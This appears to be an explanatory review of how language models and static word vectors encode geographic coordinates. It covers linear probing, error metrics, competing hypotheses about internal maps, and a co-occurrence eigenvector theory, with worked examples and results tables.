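# Spatial and geographic representations in large language models

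## What it means for a language model to locate places

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Their training text often mentions towns, rivers and countries, but usually without coordinates, and a model trained only on text never receives a map. Researchers study what information about where places are these models still learn, and in what form. Much of the present discussion goes back to *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which found that a linear regression can recover a place's approximate latitude and longitude from the numbers a model computes while processing the place's name.

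"Locating" a place can mean several things. A model may give the right coordinates for Lima when asked. Its internal numbers may let an observer work out where Lima is, whether or not the model's own answers depend on them. Or those numbers may form a map, with distances and directions that are consistent across the globe. Much of the dispute in this field is about whether being able to decode locations from a model's internal numbers is evidence of a map.

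### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer ones are split into pieces with little regard to meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023: "Hawaii" splits into "Hawai" and "i", lowercase "hawaii" into four pieces, and "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary".

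The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which is the same wherever the token turns up. This is layer 0. The list then passes through a stack of further layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a running sum, leaving aside some rescaling:

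h(layer ℓ) = h(layer 0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A token's activation at a given layer is the list of numbers in its residual stream at that layer. The list has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B and 8,192 in Llama-2-70B.

A name of several tokens has several activations at every layer. Most studies read the one at the last token because attention in these models reaches only backwards, so only that activation can draw on the whole name. At "Space" in "Space Needle", the model has no access to "Needle", and the phrase could still turn out to be "Space Station". However, Feucht and colleagues note that a famous name may be resolved before its last token, since little except the Eiffel Tower begins with "The", "E" and "iff". Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in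 Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, also warn that the last token does not in general store the entire name, because later positions can copy it from the earlier tokens. This is probably a smaller problem for geography than for spelling, since a regression on coordinates needs the identity of the place but not the letters of its name.

### Static and context-dependent vectors

Older methods give each word a single list of numbers, called a vector. They compute these vectors from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other in a body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText are the best known. Their vectors are static, so "London" has one vector that blends everything in the training text about the British capital, the city in Ontario and any other London. Shared names are common. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in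 the Era of LLMs?* (2026) counts 8,745 ambiguous names in a collection of 51,249, or 17%. Names of several words are also a problem, because the usual approach is to average the vectors of the words, which gives "Los" as much weight as "Angeles".

An entity vector avoids both problems because it belongs to one identified place, though it is still static. Wikipedia2Vec, for instance, learns a vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to that article and from the articles it shares links with.

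Above layer 0, a language model's activations depend on context. In "Ontario's London", the activation at "London" can draw on "Ontario", so the model can distinguish the city from London, England. Only earlier words can provide this context. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote names like "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County", which puts the state first and keeps the last token from being the name of a state.

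Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, argues that any claim about what a language model represents should be tested against static word vectors. No network processes the name, so whatever a regression extracts from a static vector was already present in fixed word associations. The comparison is less informative when the language model does better, because the model may only hold richer associations. Static vectors understate what associations can supply, since they pool all the uses of a word and ignore word order.

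### Latitude and longitude as targets

Latitude runs from −90° at the South Pole to 90° at the North Pole. Longitude runs from −180° to 180°, but those two values mark the same meridian, which an ordinary regression cannot represent. At the latitude of Fiji, points at 179.9° east and 179.9° west are about 21 km apart, yet their longitudes differ numerically by 359.8.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, point out this flaw along with a second one. A degree of longitude spans about 111 km at the equator but only half of that at 60° north, the latitude of Helsinki, so equal errors in degrees are unequal errors on the ground. Distances in kilometres come from the haversine formula, where r is the Earth's radius:

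d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δlat/2) + cos(lat₁) · cos(lat₂) · sin²(Δlon/2) )

Replacing longitude with its sine and cosine removes the jump at 180°, because −180° and 180° then have the same values. *A Review of Location Encoding for GeoAI* (2021) notes that this encoding still does not preserve distances on the sphere. Many probing studies keep plain degrees despite the jump. Few named places lie near the 180° meridian, so the jump has little effect on a worldwide score, but it does affect any test that concentrates on the Pacific.

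### The ridge probe

A probe is a small model that predicts some property from activations. For coordinates the standard choice is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Suppose a researcher has passed n place names through a language model and saved one activation of d numbers for each, all from the same layer. Let A be the table of activations, with n rows and d columns, and let Y hold the true latitudes and longitudes in two columns. Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise

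‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and the solution is

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. The first term of the minimised sum is the squared prediction error. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. Without it, a regression with thousands of weights would fit accidents of the particular places in the training set. To choose λ, Gurnee and Tegmark use leave-one-out cross-validation on the training places, which favours the value that best predicts each place from a fit to all the others. Barenholtz also fits an intercept, a constant that the probe adds to every prediction. When the activations have an average of zero, the intercept is just the mean position of the training places.

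A toy case with three numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Say that the intercept is 20° north, 10° east, and that the activation for "Paris" is (2, −1, 0.5). Training has produced the latitude weights (12, −3, 4) and the longitude weights (−5, −1, 6). Then:

latitude = 20 + (12 × 2) + (−3 × −1) + (4 × 0.5) = 49

longitude = 10 + (−5 × 2) + (−1 × −1) + (6 × 0.5) = 4

Paris lies at 48.86° north, 2.35° east, so the probe's estimate is off by about 120 km. For Llama-2-7B, the calculation is the same, except that the sum for each coordinate has 4,096 products.

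Researchers prefer linear probes because a more flexible probe might compute the locations itself. Barez and colleagues argue that when only a complex probe succeeds, the property may be computable from the activations without being encoded in them. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, but it may still ignore almost all of a 4,096-dimensional space and pick out the one plane in which the training places happen to fall near their true positions.

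### Measuring how well a probe does

A probe's accuracy on the places it was trained on means little, so researchers test it on places they held back. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024), following Gurnee and Tegmark, keeps 20% of about 39,500 names for testing. If one building of a university is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the university, so for New York City Gurnee and Tegmark put all the locations in one complex in the same set. A random split also leaves nearly every country represented in training. In a harder test, called a held-out region test, the researcher removes a whole country or continent from the training set and tests the probe there.

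The usual score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(true − predicted)² / Σ(true − mean)²

R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that always guesses the mean, and negative for anything worse. On a world dataset, R² can be high even when the errors are large. If the true latitudes have a standard deviation of 25° and the probe's root-mean-square error is 5°, then R² is 1 − 25/625, or 0.96, but 5° of latitude is about 556 km, a little more than the distance from London to Edinburgh. Within a small country, the true coordinates vary so little that a modest error can push R² below zero.

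Median error in kilometres is easier to picture. Half the predictions fall within that distance of the true location. The median doesn't reflect how large the worst errors are, and it treats all regions alike, although a 500 km error is worse on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also report proximity error. For Boston, this is the fraction of all places whose *predicted* points fall closer to Boston's true location than Boston's own predicted point does. Zero is ideal, and random predictions average 0.5.

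Unlike these measures, within-country correlation separates identifying a place's country from locating the place within it. The researcher subtracts each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates, then correlates what remains. A probe that puts every French town at the centre of France scores zero, even if its world map looks good.

### Three hypotheses

On one view, a language model stores the location of each place as a separate fact, as a lookup table would. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of storage, for entities in general, as associative memory, in which each entity has an arbitrary vector that works as a key and the associations are stored separately in the model's weights. The vectors for Lille and Paris would be no more alike than those for Lille and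 Osaka, but the model might still answer questions about all three correctly.

**Regional association.** Here the activations for French towns have something in common, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and so the same words surround them in text. Gurnee and Tegmark explain how a probe could produce a map from this. Suppose that each country has its own component in the activations, unrelated to the others. The probe can give the French component a latitude weight of 46 and a longitude weight of 2, the Japanese component 36 and 138, and so on for every country. The probe then places every town in the middle of its country. The plot looks like a map, but the layout of the countries came from the coordinates that the researcher supplied to train the probe.

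On the internal-coordinates view, a model's activations encode the layout of places. One direction in the activations tracks north and another tracks east, and the same directions apply to places in Chile and in China. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the general form of this storage geometric memory, in which the arrangement of the vectors encodes relations even between entities that never appeared together in training. The strict version of the view holds that the model's representation is isomorphic to physical geography. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applies this standard.

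| Hypothesis | New places in familiar countries | Places inside one country | Regions absent from probe training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts | No better than guessing the average position | No correct ordering | No better than guessing |
| Regional association | Right country or region, so R² can be high | Little ordering beyond what provinces and districts supply | Places land near familiar regions with similar associations |
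| Internal coordinates | Close to the true position | Largely correct order, north to south and east to west | Roughly the right position, or at least the right arrangement among themselves |

High accuracy on a random split is evidence against separate facts, but it does not distinguish regional association from internal coordinates, since both predict it. Distinguishing them requires tests within countries and on regions absent from the probe's training set, but neither test is conclusive. A Breton town shares words with other Breton towns as well as with France, and enough associations at different scales would produce some correct ordering within a country without any coordinate system. If the training set contains no South American places, regional association predicts that the probe will place Bogotá too close to Spain because of the shared language. But the probe could also fail on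 a model with real internal coordinates, if those coordinates curve and the probe extrapolates in a straight line beyond the places it was fitted to. Success on an absent continent would therefore be stronger evidence for internal coordinates than failure would be against them.

The last two hypotheses can also agree about where the structure comes from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, treat a place's coordinates as a hidden variable that governs which words occur together. If associations fade smoothly with distance, they could produce a coordinate system. The tests can examine whether the result is a set of regional labels or positions that vary continuously and in the same way everywhere.

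### Decoding and use

Successfully decoding a location from a model's activations does not show that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain information that later layers never use, such as leftovers from earlier processing. A probe may also pick up something that merely correlates with location. Gurnee and Tegmark likewise warn that their own regression probes could be combining simpler features, and that the model could actually be using those features instead. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and check whether the model's output about the place changes accordingly.

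## Geography recovered from word counts and word vectors

Before large language models existed, cognitive scientists studied how much geography a person could learn from reading by testing methods that do little more than count words. If these methods can recover the layout of a country, associations between words are enough to produce it.

### City maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, proposed that "cities that are located together are debated together". They studied 50 large American cities using mid-1990s samples of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, with 3 to 5 million words from each. Samples of this size are too small to rely on counts of how often two cities share a paragraph. Memphis and Nashville, for example, may never appear in the same paragraph even though both are in Tennessee.

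Latent semantic analysis (LSA) compares the contexts of words instead. It starts from a table with one row per word and one column per paragraph. For the *New York Times* the table had 53,263 rows and 35,299 columns. Each cell holds a logarithm of the number of times the word occurs in the paragraph, multiplied by a weight that is low for words spread evenly over all paragraphs, such as "the". A standard operation called singular value decomposition then factors this table, A, into three:

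A = UΣVᵀ

The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which measure how much of the table each dimension accounts for. Louwerse and Zwaan kept the 300 dimensions with the largest values and dropped the rest, which left every word with a vector of 300 numbers. Since 300 dimensions cannot reproduce every cell, words from similar paragraphs end up with similar vectors, even if they never occur together. Memphis and Nashville can become similar because both occur with "Tennessee". The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

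cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For 50 cities this gives a 50 × 50 table of similarities. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns such a table into a map. First, the researcher converts the similarities into dissimilarities δ, so that the most similar cities have the smallest values. The algorithm then places 50 points on a plane, measures the distances d between them, and keeps moving the points to reduce the mismatch between d and δ. The usual measure of mismatch is called stress, with sums over all pairs of cities:

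stress = √( Σ(dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ² )

The algorithm stops when further moves make almost no difference. Three cities with dissimilarities of 3, 4 and 5, for example, would form a right-angled triangle. The table doesn't determine which corner is north, and the triangle's mirror image fits equally well. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore compared MDS maps with real ones using bidimensional regression, which shifts, turns and rescales one set of points to fit the other and gives a correlation, r, between the two.

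The correlation was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. These correlations are modest, since even the highest corresponds to only 28% of the variance in the cities' positions. But ambiguous words made the task difficult. "Washington" can be a state or the capital, and the vector for "New York" was about as similar to "a new house" (0.57) as to New Mexico (0.52).

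Shared state names could also account for the result, because newspaper stories often open with a city followed by its state. Louwerse and Zwaan repeated the analysis without LSA on Google's trillion-word Web 1T collection, counting two cities as co-occurring only when they appeared within the same four or five words. The correlation was 0.32, so the newspaper format is probably not the whole explanation.

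Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012), in *The Chinese Route Argument*, estimated city positions that correlated with the true ones at 0.57 for 48 Chinese cities, using Chinese books, and 0.53 for 50 Middle Eastern cities, using Arabic books and news. To see what correlation the regression produces by chance, they randomly re-paired the estimated and true positions 1,000 times. The average was 0.13, which makes the *New York Times* result look even weaker.

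Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, point out that the data in this early work could not separate latitude from longitude, or a map from one with north and south reversed. For example, the first MDS axis followed longitude for the American cities but latitude for the Chinese ones.

Some of the weakness came from the settings. Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, reran the American study on larger samples of the same newspapers and left out the shortest documents, which raised the average correlation to 0.66. They then supplied real coordinates, which MDS on its own lacks. They treated the positions of 1,283 other American places as known and looked up which of these each of the 50 cities was most strongly associated with in the Web 1T collection. Their measure of association was pointwise mutual information (PMI),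 where P(x, y) is the probability that two names occur together:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

Dividing by the names' separate probabilities keeps a city like New York from seeming close to every other city just because it is mentioned often. For each city, Recchia and Louwerse took the most strongly associated places, discarded those more than 600 miles from the centre of the group, and averaged the latitudes and longitudes of the rest. The correlation with the true map rose to between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many associated places they used.

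This procedure has no internal coordinates. It needs only a list of places associated with each city and the positions of those places. The researchers provide the positions, as they do when they train a probe.

### Readers, map learners and invented maps

Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that co-occurrences of city names in Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predict where those fictional cities lie on the map of Middle-earth. The plot may help, because the characters travel and the story reaches neighbouring places one after another.

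Louwerse and Benesh also asked people who had read Tolkien's texts and people who had memorised a map to locate the cities. The two groups gave very similar answers. The estimates computed from the text predicted the readers' answers better than those of the map learners, as one would expect if readers pick up some of the same associations.

The American study had produced similar evidence. Its 28 students from Memphis marked the 50 cities on a blank sheet, and their average placements correlated at 0.81 with true longitude and 0.83 with true latitude, well above the correlations for any of the newspaper maps. The students' map also resembled the newspaper maps more than it would have if they were alike only because both resembled the real country. Latitude on the *New York Times* map correlated at 0.40 with true latitude, so on that assumption it should have correlated with latitude on the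 students' map at about 0.40 × 0.83, or 0.33. The correlation was 0.59. The students and the newspaper text therefore had some errors in common, though this does not show that the students got theirs from reading.

None of these studies shows which features of the text carry the geography. Writers might mention neighbouring cities together more often, or the content of the sentences might matter, as when a text states that one city is north of another. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) separated these two possibilities with artificial text in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*. They invented maps of 20 cities and wrote a short statement for every pair, such as "A north_of B" or "A near B". Every statement was equally frequent in one set of texts, while in the other, statements about nearby cities were more frequent than statements about distant ones.

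Four standard methods (LSA, GloVe, a version of Word2Vec and a variant of PMI) mostly failed on the first set. Their correlations with the true maps were between 0.06 and 0.47, apart from two results of 0.77 on a map where the cities formed two clusters. On the second set, 23 of the 24 results were between 0.67 and 1.00. So these methods depend almost entirely on neighbouring cities being mentioned together more often.

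The explicit directions were of little use to the word-count models because these models ignore word order. If A is north of B, the text contains both "A north_of B" and "B south_of A", so each city occurs once with "north" and once with "south". Avery and colleagues reconstructed the maps from the evenly sampled text with a different model, which stores every statement separately and compares contexts only when it retrieves them. Text can therefore hold geographical information that word counts miss. A language model processes words in order and could in principle use this information.

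### Regression from word vectors

In 2015, researchers began to predict real coordinates from static word vectors, much as later probing studies do from activations. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used 1,000-dimensional Word2Vec vectors learned from 100 billion words of news. They trained a probe to predict hundreds of facts from the database Freebase, including latitude, longitude, income per head and fertility rate. The data covered 260 countries and 1,645 cities, and they used 60% of each set for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. Their probe was a logistic regression, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, so they rescaled every target to that range.

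The probe predicted location better than any other numerical fact about countries. Gupta and colleagues ranked countries from south to north and from west to east, and the predicted rank of a typical test country was off by about 7% of the length of the list, compared with 30% for guessing the average. Distances calculated from the predicted coordinates had a correlation with true distances of 0.88 for cities and 0.49 for countries. For cosines between the original vectors, the correlations were only 0.45 and 0.36 in absolute value. The results may be better for cities because the training data included almost 1,000 cities but only about 156 countries. Most test cities also had other cities from the same country in the training set.

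Culture distorted the cosines, which put German and Spanish cities much too far apart and Spanish and Mexican cities too close together. The regression removed the first error and reduced the second, because it can ignore the parts of a vector that are unrelated to location. It still placed Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, where the Seychelles and Mauritius are, and moved Panama, El Salvador and Nicaragua towards South America. The regional-association hypothesis predicts this kind of error, where a small tropical island state ends up among places that texts describe in the same terms.

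The probe predicted countries' calling codes from Word2Vec vectors nearly as well as their coordinates, because calling codes depend on region. Codes beginning with 2 are mostly African, and those beginning with 3 or 4 are European. The probe did worse than guessing the average on ISO country numbers, which follow rough alphabetical order. Its success with calling codes is not a good reason to conclude that Word2Vec represents the telephone system. The probe could also have predicted latitude and longitude because, at a coarse scale, they depend on region too.

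Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, measured error in kilometres and compared many kinds of vectors. They began with 640 cities and removed names of several words, ambiguous names and names missing from some of the vector sets, which left 440. Of these, 124 well-known and evenly spread cities served for training and 316 for testing. To avoid the jump in longitude at 180°, they converted each position to a point on a sphere:

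x = cos(lat) · cos(lon), y = cos(lat) · sin(lon), z = sin(lat)

A ridge regression predicted the three values, and the researchers then moved each predicted point to the surface of the globe and measured the distance to the true one. Placing cities at random gives an average error of 10,007 km, a quarter of the way round the Earth. Vectors of random numbers gave 10,040 km. All the real vectors did far better:

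| Vectors | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| LSA | 1,437 km | 1,159 km |
| fastText | 1,686 km | 1,429 km |
| Word2Vec, context of five words | 1,985 km | 1,642 km |
| GloVe, 840 billion words | 2,044 km | 1,681 km |
| Word2Vec, context of two words | 2,279 km | 1,762 km |
| GloVe, 6 billion words | 2,604 km | 2,116 km |
| Word2Vec, grammatical context | 3,240 km | 2,464 km |

LSA, the oldest method in the comparison, did best. It also uses the widest context, a whole document, while the others use a few surrounding words. Among the three Word2Vec versions, wider contexts also gave lower errors. A narrow or grammatical context mostly reflects what kind of word "Lyon" is, which doesn't distinguish it from other city names. A wide context also reflects the text's topic, such as France. Context width is only a likely explanation, because the methods differ in other ways too.

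For most of the vectors, about 90% of the test cities fell within 2,500 km of their true positions. The errors for the other cities were much larger, and Konkol and colleagues traced them mainly to ambiguous names. Kobe shares its name with the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and Bismarck, the capital of North Dakota, with the German chancellor. Rare names did no worse than common ones in this set, whereas in the newspaper study the least-mentioned cities generally had the lowest correlations.

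### Word2Vec against BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* compared static word vectors with language models. It covered 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants and 249 countries and territories, each represented by its central point. The language models were GPT-2 and the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, while GPT-2 predicts the next word from the text before it. The researchers put each name into three short sentences, "He lives in X", "She moved to X" and "I come from X", and averaged the activations of the name's tokens over the last four layers. Word2Vec supplied one static vector of 300 numbers per name.

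They trained two probes on 80% of the places and tested them on the rest, with five-fold cross-validation for countries. One was a lasso, a linear regression whose penalty drives many weights to exactly zero. The other was a small neural network with 100 hidden units. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the places, trained the same probe on the shuffled data, and averaged the error over ten repetitions. The score is the share of this control error that the real probe eliminates:

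error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error)

With the network probe, for instance, Word2Vec had an average error of 2,612 km on cities, against 7,825 km after shuffling, so the error reduction is 1 − 2,612/7,825, or 0.67. The results for cities were:

| Vectors | Lasso: mean error | Lasso: error reduction | Network: mean error | Network: error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 km | 0.50 | 2,612 km | 0.67 |
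| BERT base | 3,780 km | 0.45 | 4,195 km | 0.48 |
| BERT large | 3,077 km | 0.56 | 3,315 km | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa base | 4,148 km | 0.40 | 4,278 km | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa large | 3,686 km | 0.47 | 3,876 km | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 km | 0.36 | 4,613 km | 0.42 |

Countries were somewhat harder to locate. The paper puts the typical average error at 2,500 to 5,000 km, which is enough to find the right continent but not much more. On cities, Word2Vec beat every language model with the network probe and came second to BERT large with the lasso. On countries, it was almost level with BERT large with the network probe and came third with the lasso.

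For all five language models, the network probe had a larger error in kilometres than the lasso but a better error reduction, because it did even worse than the lasso on the shuffled data, with errors of around 8,000 km against 6,900 km. Error reductions from different probes are therefore not comparable. The control is also easy to beat, since a probe that identified only a city's continent would do much better than one trained on shuffled coordinates.

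Given the same vectors for a pair of countries, a classifier could tell whether the two countries share a border 81% to 87% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Word vectors can evidently encode which countries are neighbours without accurately encoding where they are in the world.

Word2Vec, a static method, probably kept up with newer and larger models partly because the task offered the language models little context to use. "He lives in X" gives almost no information about where X is, so a model had to rely on what it had learned about the name. A Word2Vec vector already summarizes every context in which the name appeared during training, and those contexts contain the regional vocabulary. Word2Vec was also trained on at least 100 billion words of news, compared with 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia for BERT.

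The researchers' method of reading the activations may also have lowered the language models' scores. They averaged over all the tokens of a name, including early fragments that carry little information about the city, and used only the last four layers. In those layers, the activations for different cities pointed in nearly the same direction. GPT-2's activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 for cities in the same country and 0.89 for cities in different countries, compared with 0.51 and 0.24 for Word2Vec. A probe can still use small differences, but the researchers did not tune the lasso's penalty for each model. Small gaps in the table are therefore weak evidence about which model encodes more geographic information.

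The choice of cities and probe also affects the errors in kilometres. Konkol and colleagues had errors of about 2,000 km with a similar Word2Vec model and a linear probe, compared with 3,447 km here. They had removed ambiguous names, tuned the probe's penalty and predicted points on a sphere, all of which probably helped.

### Few places and small models

Barenholtz reports that Gurnee and Tegmark consider the Rome paper limited because it used a few hundred cities and small models. The Rome paper used 3,527 cities, so "a few hundred" better describes the 440 used by Konkol and colleagues. The criticism still has some merit, because people write far more about large cities than about villages or single buildings, which makes even 3,527 large cities a favourable sample. Barenholtz has since tested static vectors on Gurnee and Tegmark's own set of nearly 40,000 places, and the vectors still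 account for 50% to 59% of the variance in coordinates.

The point about small models is stronger. GPT-2 did worst in the Rome paper, but its results don't show what a model many times larger has learned. In the same paper, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa had smaller errors than the base versions with both probes, for both cities and countries. The paper's conclusion that language models encode "limited geographic information" therefore applies to the models of its day.

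Studies have found that word vectors learned only from co-occurrence contain enough information to place most well-known cities in roughly the right part of the world.

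## Why words for nearby places acquire a map-like geometry

In 2026, Karkada and colleagues presented a mathematical explanation at ICML, a machine-learning conference, for why a table of word counts should contain something like a north–south or an east–west direction. They assume that the association between two place names depends only on the distance between the places. Word vectors learned from such associations then vary in smooth waves across the map, and a linear probe can add the waves together to get latitude and longitude.

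### From co-occurrence to eigenvectors

The theory starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of association that Recchia and Louwerse used, but with natural logarithms instead of base 2. For words that never co-occur, PMI is minus infinity, which is awkward for any method that tries to fit the whole table. The normalised co-occurrence matrix, M*, avoids this problem:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [ ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) ]

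Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual probabilities. The entries of M* lie between −2 and 2 and are zero for words that co-occur as often as chance would predict. For moderate associations, they are close to PMI. If two words co-occur twice as often as chance would predict, PMI is 0.69 and M* is 0.67, but at ten times the chance rate, PMI is 2.30 and M* is only 1.64.

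Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what Word2Vec learns from these statistics. Word2Vec raises the dot product of two words' vectors when the words co-occur and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. In a close approximation to its training objective, a pair whose vectors have dot product x contributes

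Pᵢⱼ(x²/4 − x) + PᵢPⱼ(x²/4 + x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = M*ᵢⱼ, so training pulls every dot product towards the matching entry of M*.

With 10,000 words and only 200 numbers per word, the dot products cannot match every entry, and the best compromise comes from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that the matrix rescales without otherwise changing: M*v = λv. The factor λ is its eigenvalue. M* is a sum of patterns built from its eigenvectors, and those with the largest eigenvalues account for most of it. If all pairs count equally in the fit, the best vectors of d numbers use the top d eigenvectors, each scaled to length 1:

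vector of word i = ( √λ₁ · v₁(i), √λ₂ · v₂(i), …, √λ_d · v_d(i) )

Any rotation of these vectors fits equally well. When training starts from very small random vectors, the model learns the eigenvectors one at a time, beginning with the one with the largest eigenvalue. On two billion words of Wikipedia, the first three directions corresponded roughly to biography, government and geography. The geography direction was associated with words like "adjacent", "located" and "northeast". The approximation evidently loses little accuracy. Vectors computed directly from M* scored 66.3% on a standard set of word analogies, compared with 68.0% for Word2Vec itself and 8.4% for vectors fitted to the PMI table.

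### The symmetry assumption

For places, Karkada and colleagues assume that

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · f(distance between i and j)

After correcting for how common each name is, how often two town names appear together depends only on the distance between the towns. The names of any two towns 100 km apart should appear together more often than chance by the same factor, whether the towns are in Norway or Peru and whether or not a border separates them. This is called translation symmetry, because moving both towns by the same amount leaves their association unchanged. M* then also depends only on distance.

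The assumption also explains why word-count methods mostly failed on the evenly sampled texts of Avery and colleagues. In those texts, the association between place words did not vary with distance, so M* contained no layout to learn.

Is the assumption true of real text? Karkada and colleagues plot the association between months, and between years, against the interval separating them, and find a good fit to an exponential decline. They show no such plot for places. The best direct evidence comes from geographers. Hu, Ye and Shaw (2017), in *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles*, counted how often pairs of 100 major US cities appeared in the same article, using more than 500,000 articles from the *Guardian*. They fitted a "gravity model", which has the same form as the symmetry assumption:

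articles mentioning both ∝ (articles mentioning i × articles mentioning j) / distance^β

The best fit had β = 0.23 and an R² of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. At that value of β, doubling the distance reduces joint mentions by only 15%. An earlier study of a different news outlet found a β of 0.2. The R² also reflects the cities' overall frequencies, so it doesn't measure how much distance alone explains. Hu and colleagues also left out pairs that never appeared together, which probably makes the decline look shallower than it is.

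The decline varied a lot by topic. β was 0.61 for disasters, 0.37 for crime, 0.08 for sport and 0.03 for human-interest stories, where distance hardly mattered. A model trained on disaster reports should therefore get a stronger geographic signal than one trained on celebrity news. Whole articles are a much wider context than the 16 words on either side that Karkada and colleagues count, so these exponents may not apply to their word vectors.

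*Onomastics 2.0* (2013) compared the co-occurrence patterns of city names in Wikipedia and found that their similarity correlates strongly with geographic distance. However, it averaged the distances within each of 1,000 similarity bands, which hides how much individual pairs depart from the trend. Together, these studies support the claim that similarity generally declines with distance, but not the stricter claim that it depends only on distance.

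### Four towns on a line

A small example shows how a position can come out of a table of associations. Suppose that towns A, B, C and D lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and that the entry of M* for each pair is 0.5 to the power of their distance:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

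An entry of 0.5 means neighbouring towns co-occur about 1.67 times as often as they would by chance. The table contains only the strength of each association, not coordinates.

The first step is to centre the table, by subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean and adding back the overall mean. This removes what all four towns have in common and leaves their differences. Row A becomes 0.578, −0.016, −0.266, −0.297. The leading eigenvector of the centred table is (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1), with eigenvalue 1. Multiplying it by row A confirms the first entry:

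(0.578 × 1) + (−0.016 × 0.5) + (−0.266 × −0.5) + (−0.297 × −1) = 1

The eigenvector puts the towns in the right order, and its correlation with their true positions is 0.99. Its sign is arbitrary, since (−1, −0.5, 0.5, 1) is an equally good eigenvector, so the correlation could also be −0.99. The true gaps between neighboring towns are equal, but in the eigenvector the gap between B and C is twice as large as the other two, so the line is squeezed at its ends.

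Two more eigenvectors complete the picture:

| Eigenvector | A | B | C | D | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5625 |
| Third | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.375 |

A linear probe that uses only the first predicts positions of 0.1, 0.8, 2.2 and 2.9, for an R² of 0.98. The second is no help, because it gives both ends of the line the same value. Adding the third makes all four predictions exact:

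position = 1.5 − (1.4 × first) − (0.2 × third)

### Slow and fast waves

From A to D, the first eigenvector changes sign once, the second twice and the third three times, while the eigenvalues fall. This pattern is general. Multiplying a table of this kind by a list of values replaces each place's value with a weighted sum over all places, in which near ones count most. The sum is large when values vary slowly across the map, because neighbours have similar values, and small when they vary quickly, because positive and negative neighbours cancel. Slowly varying eigenvectors therefore have large eigenvalues, and word vectors with few dimensions keep them and drop the quickly varying ones.

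Karkada and colleagues prove that, on an evenly spaced grid that wraps around at its edges, the eigenvectors are exactly sines and cosines. They also solve the case of a line with two ends where association declines exponentially, as exp(−distance/σ). For a wave of frequency k, the eigenvalue is

λ = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

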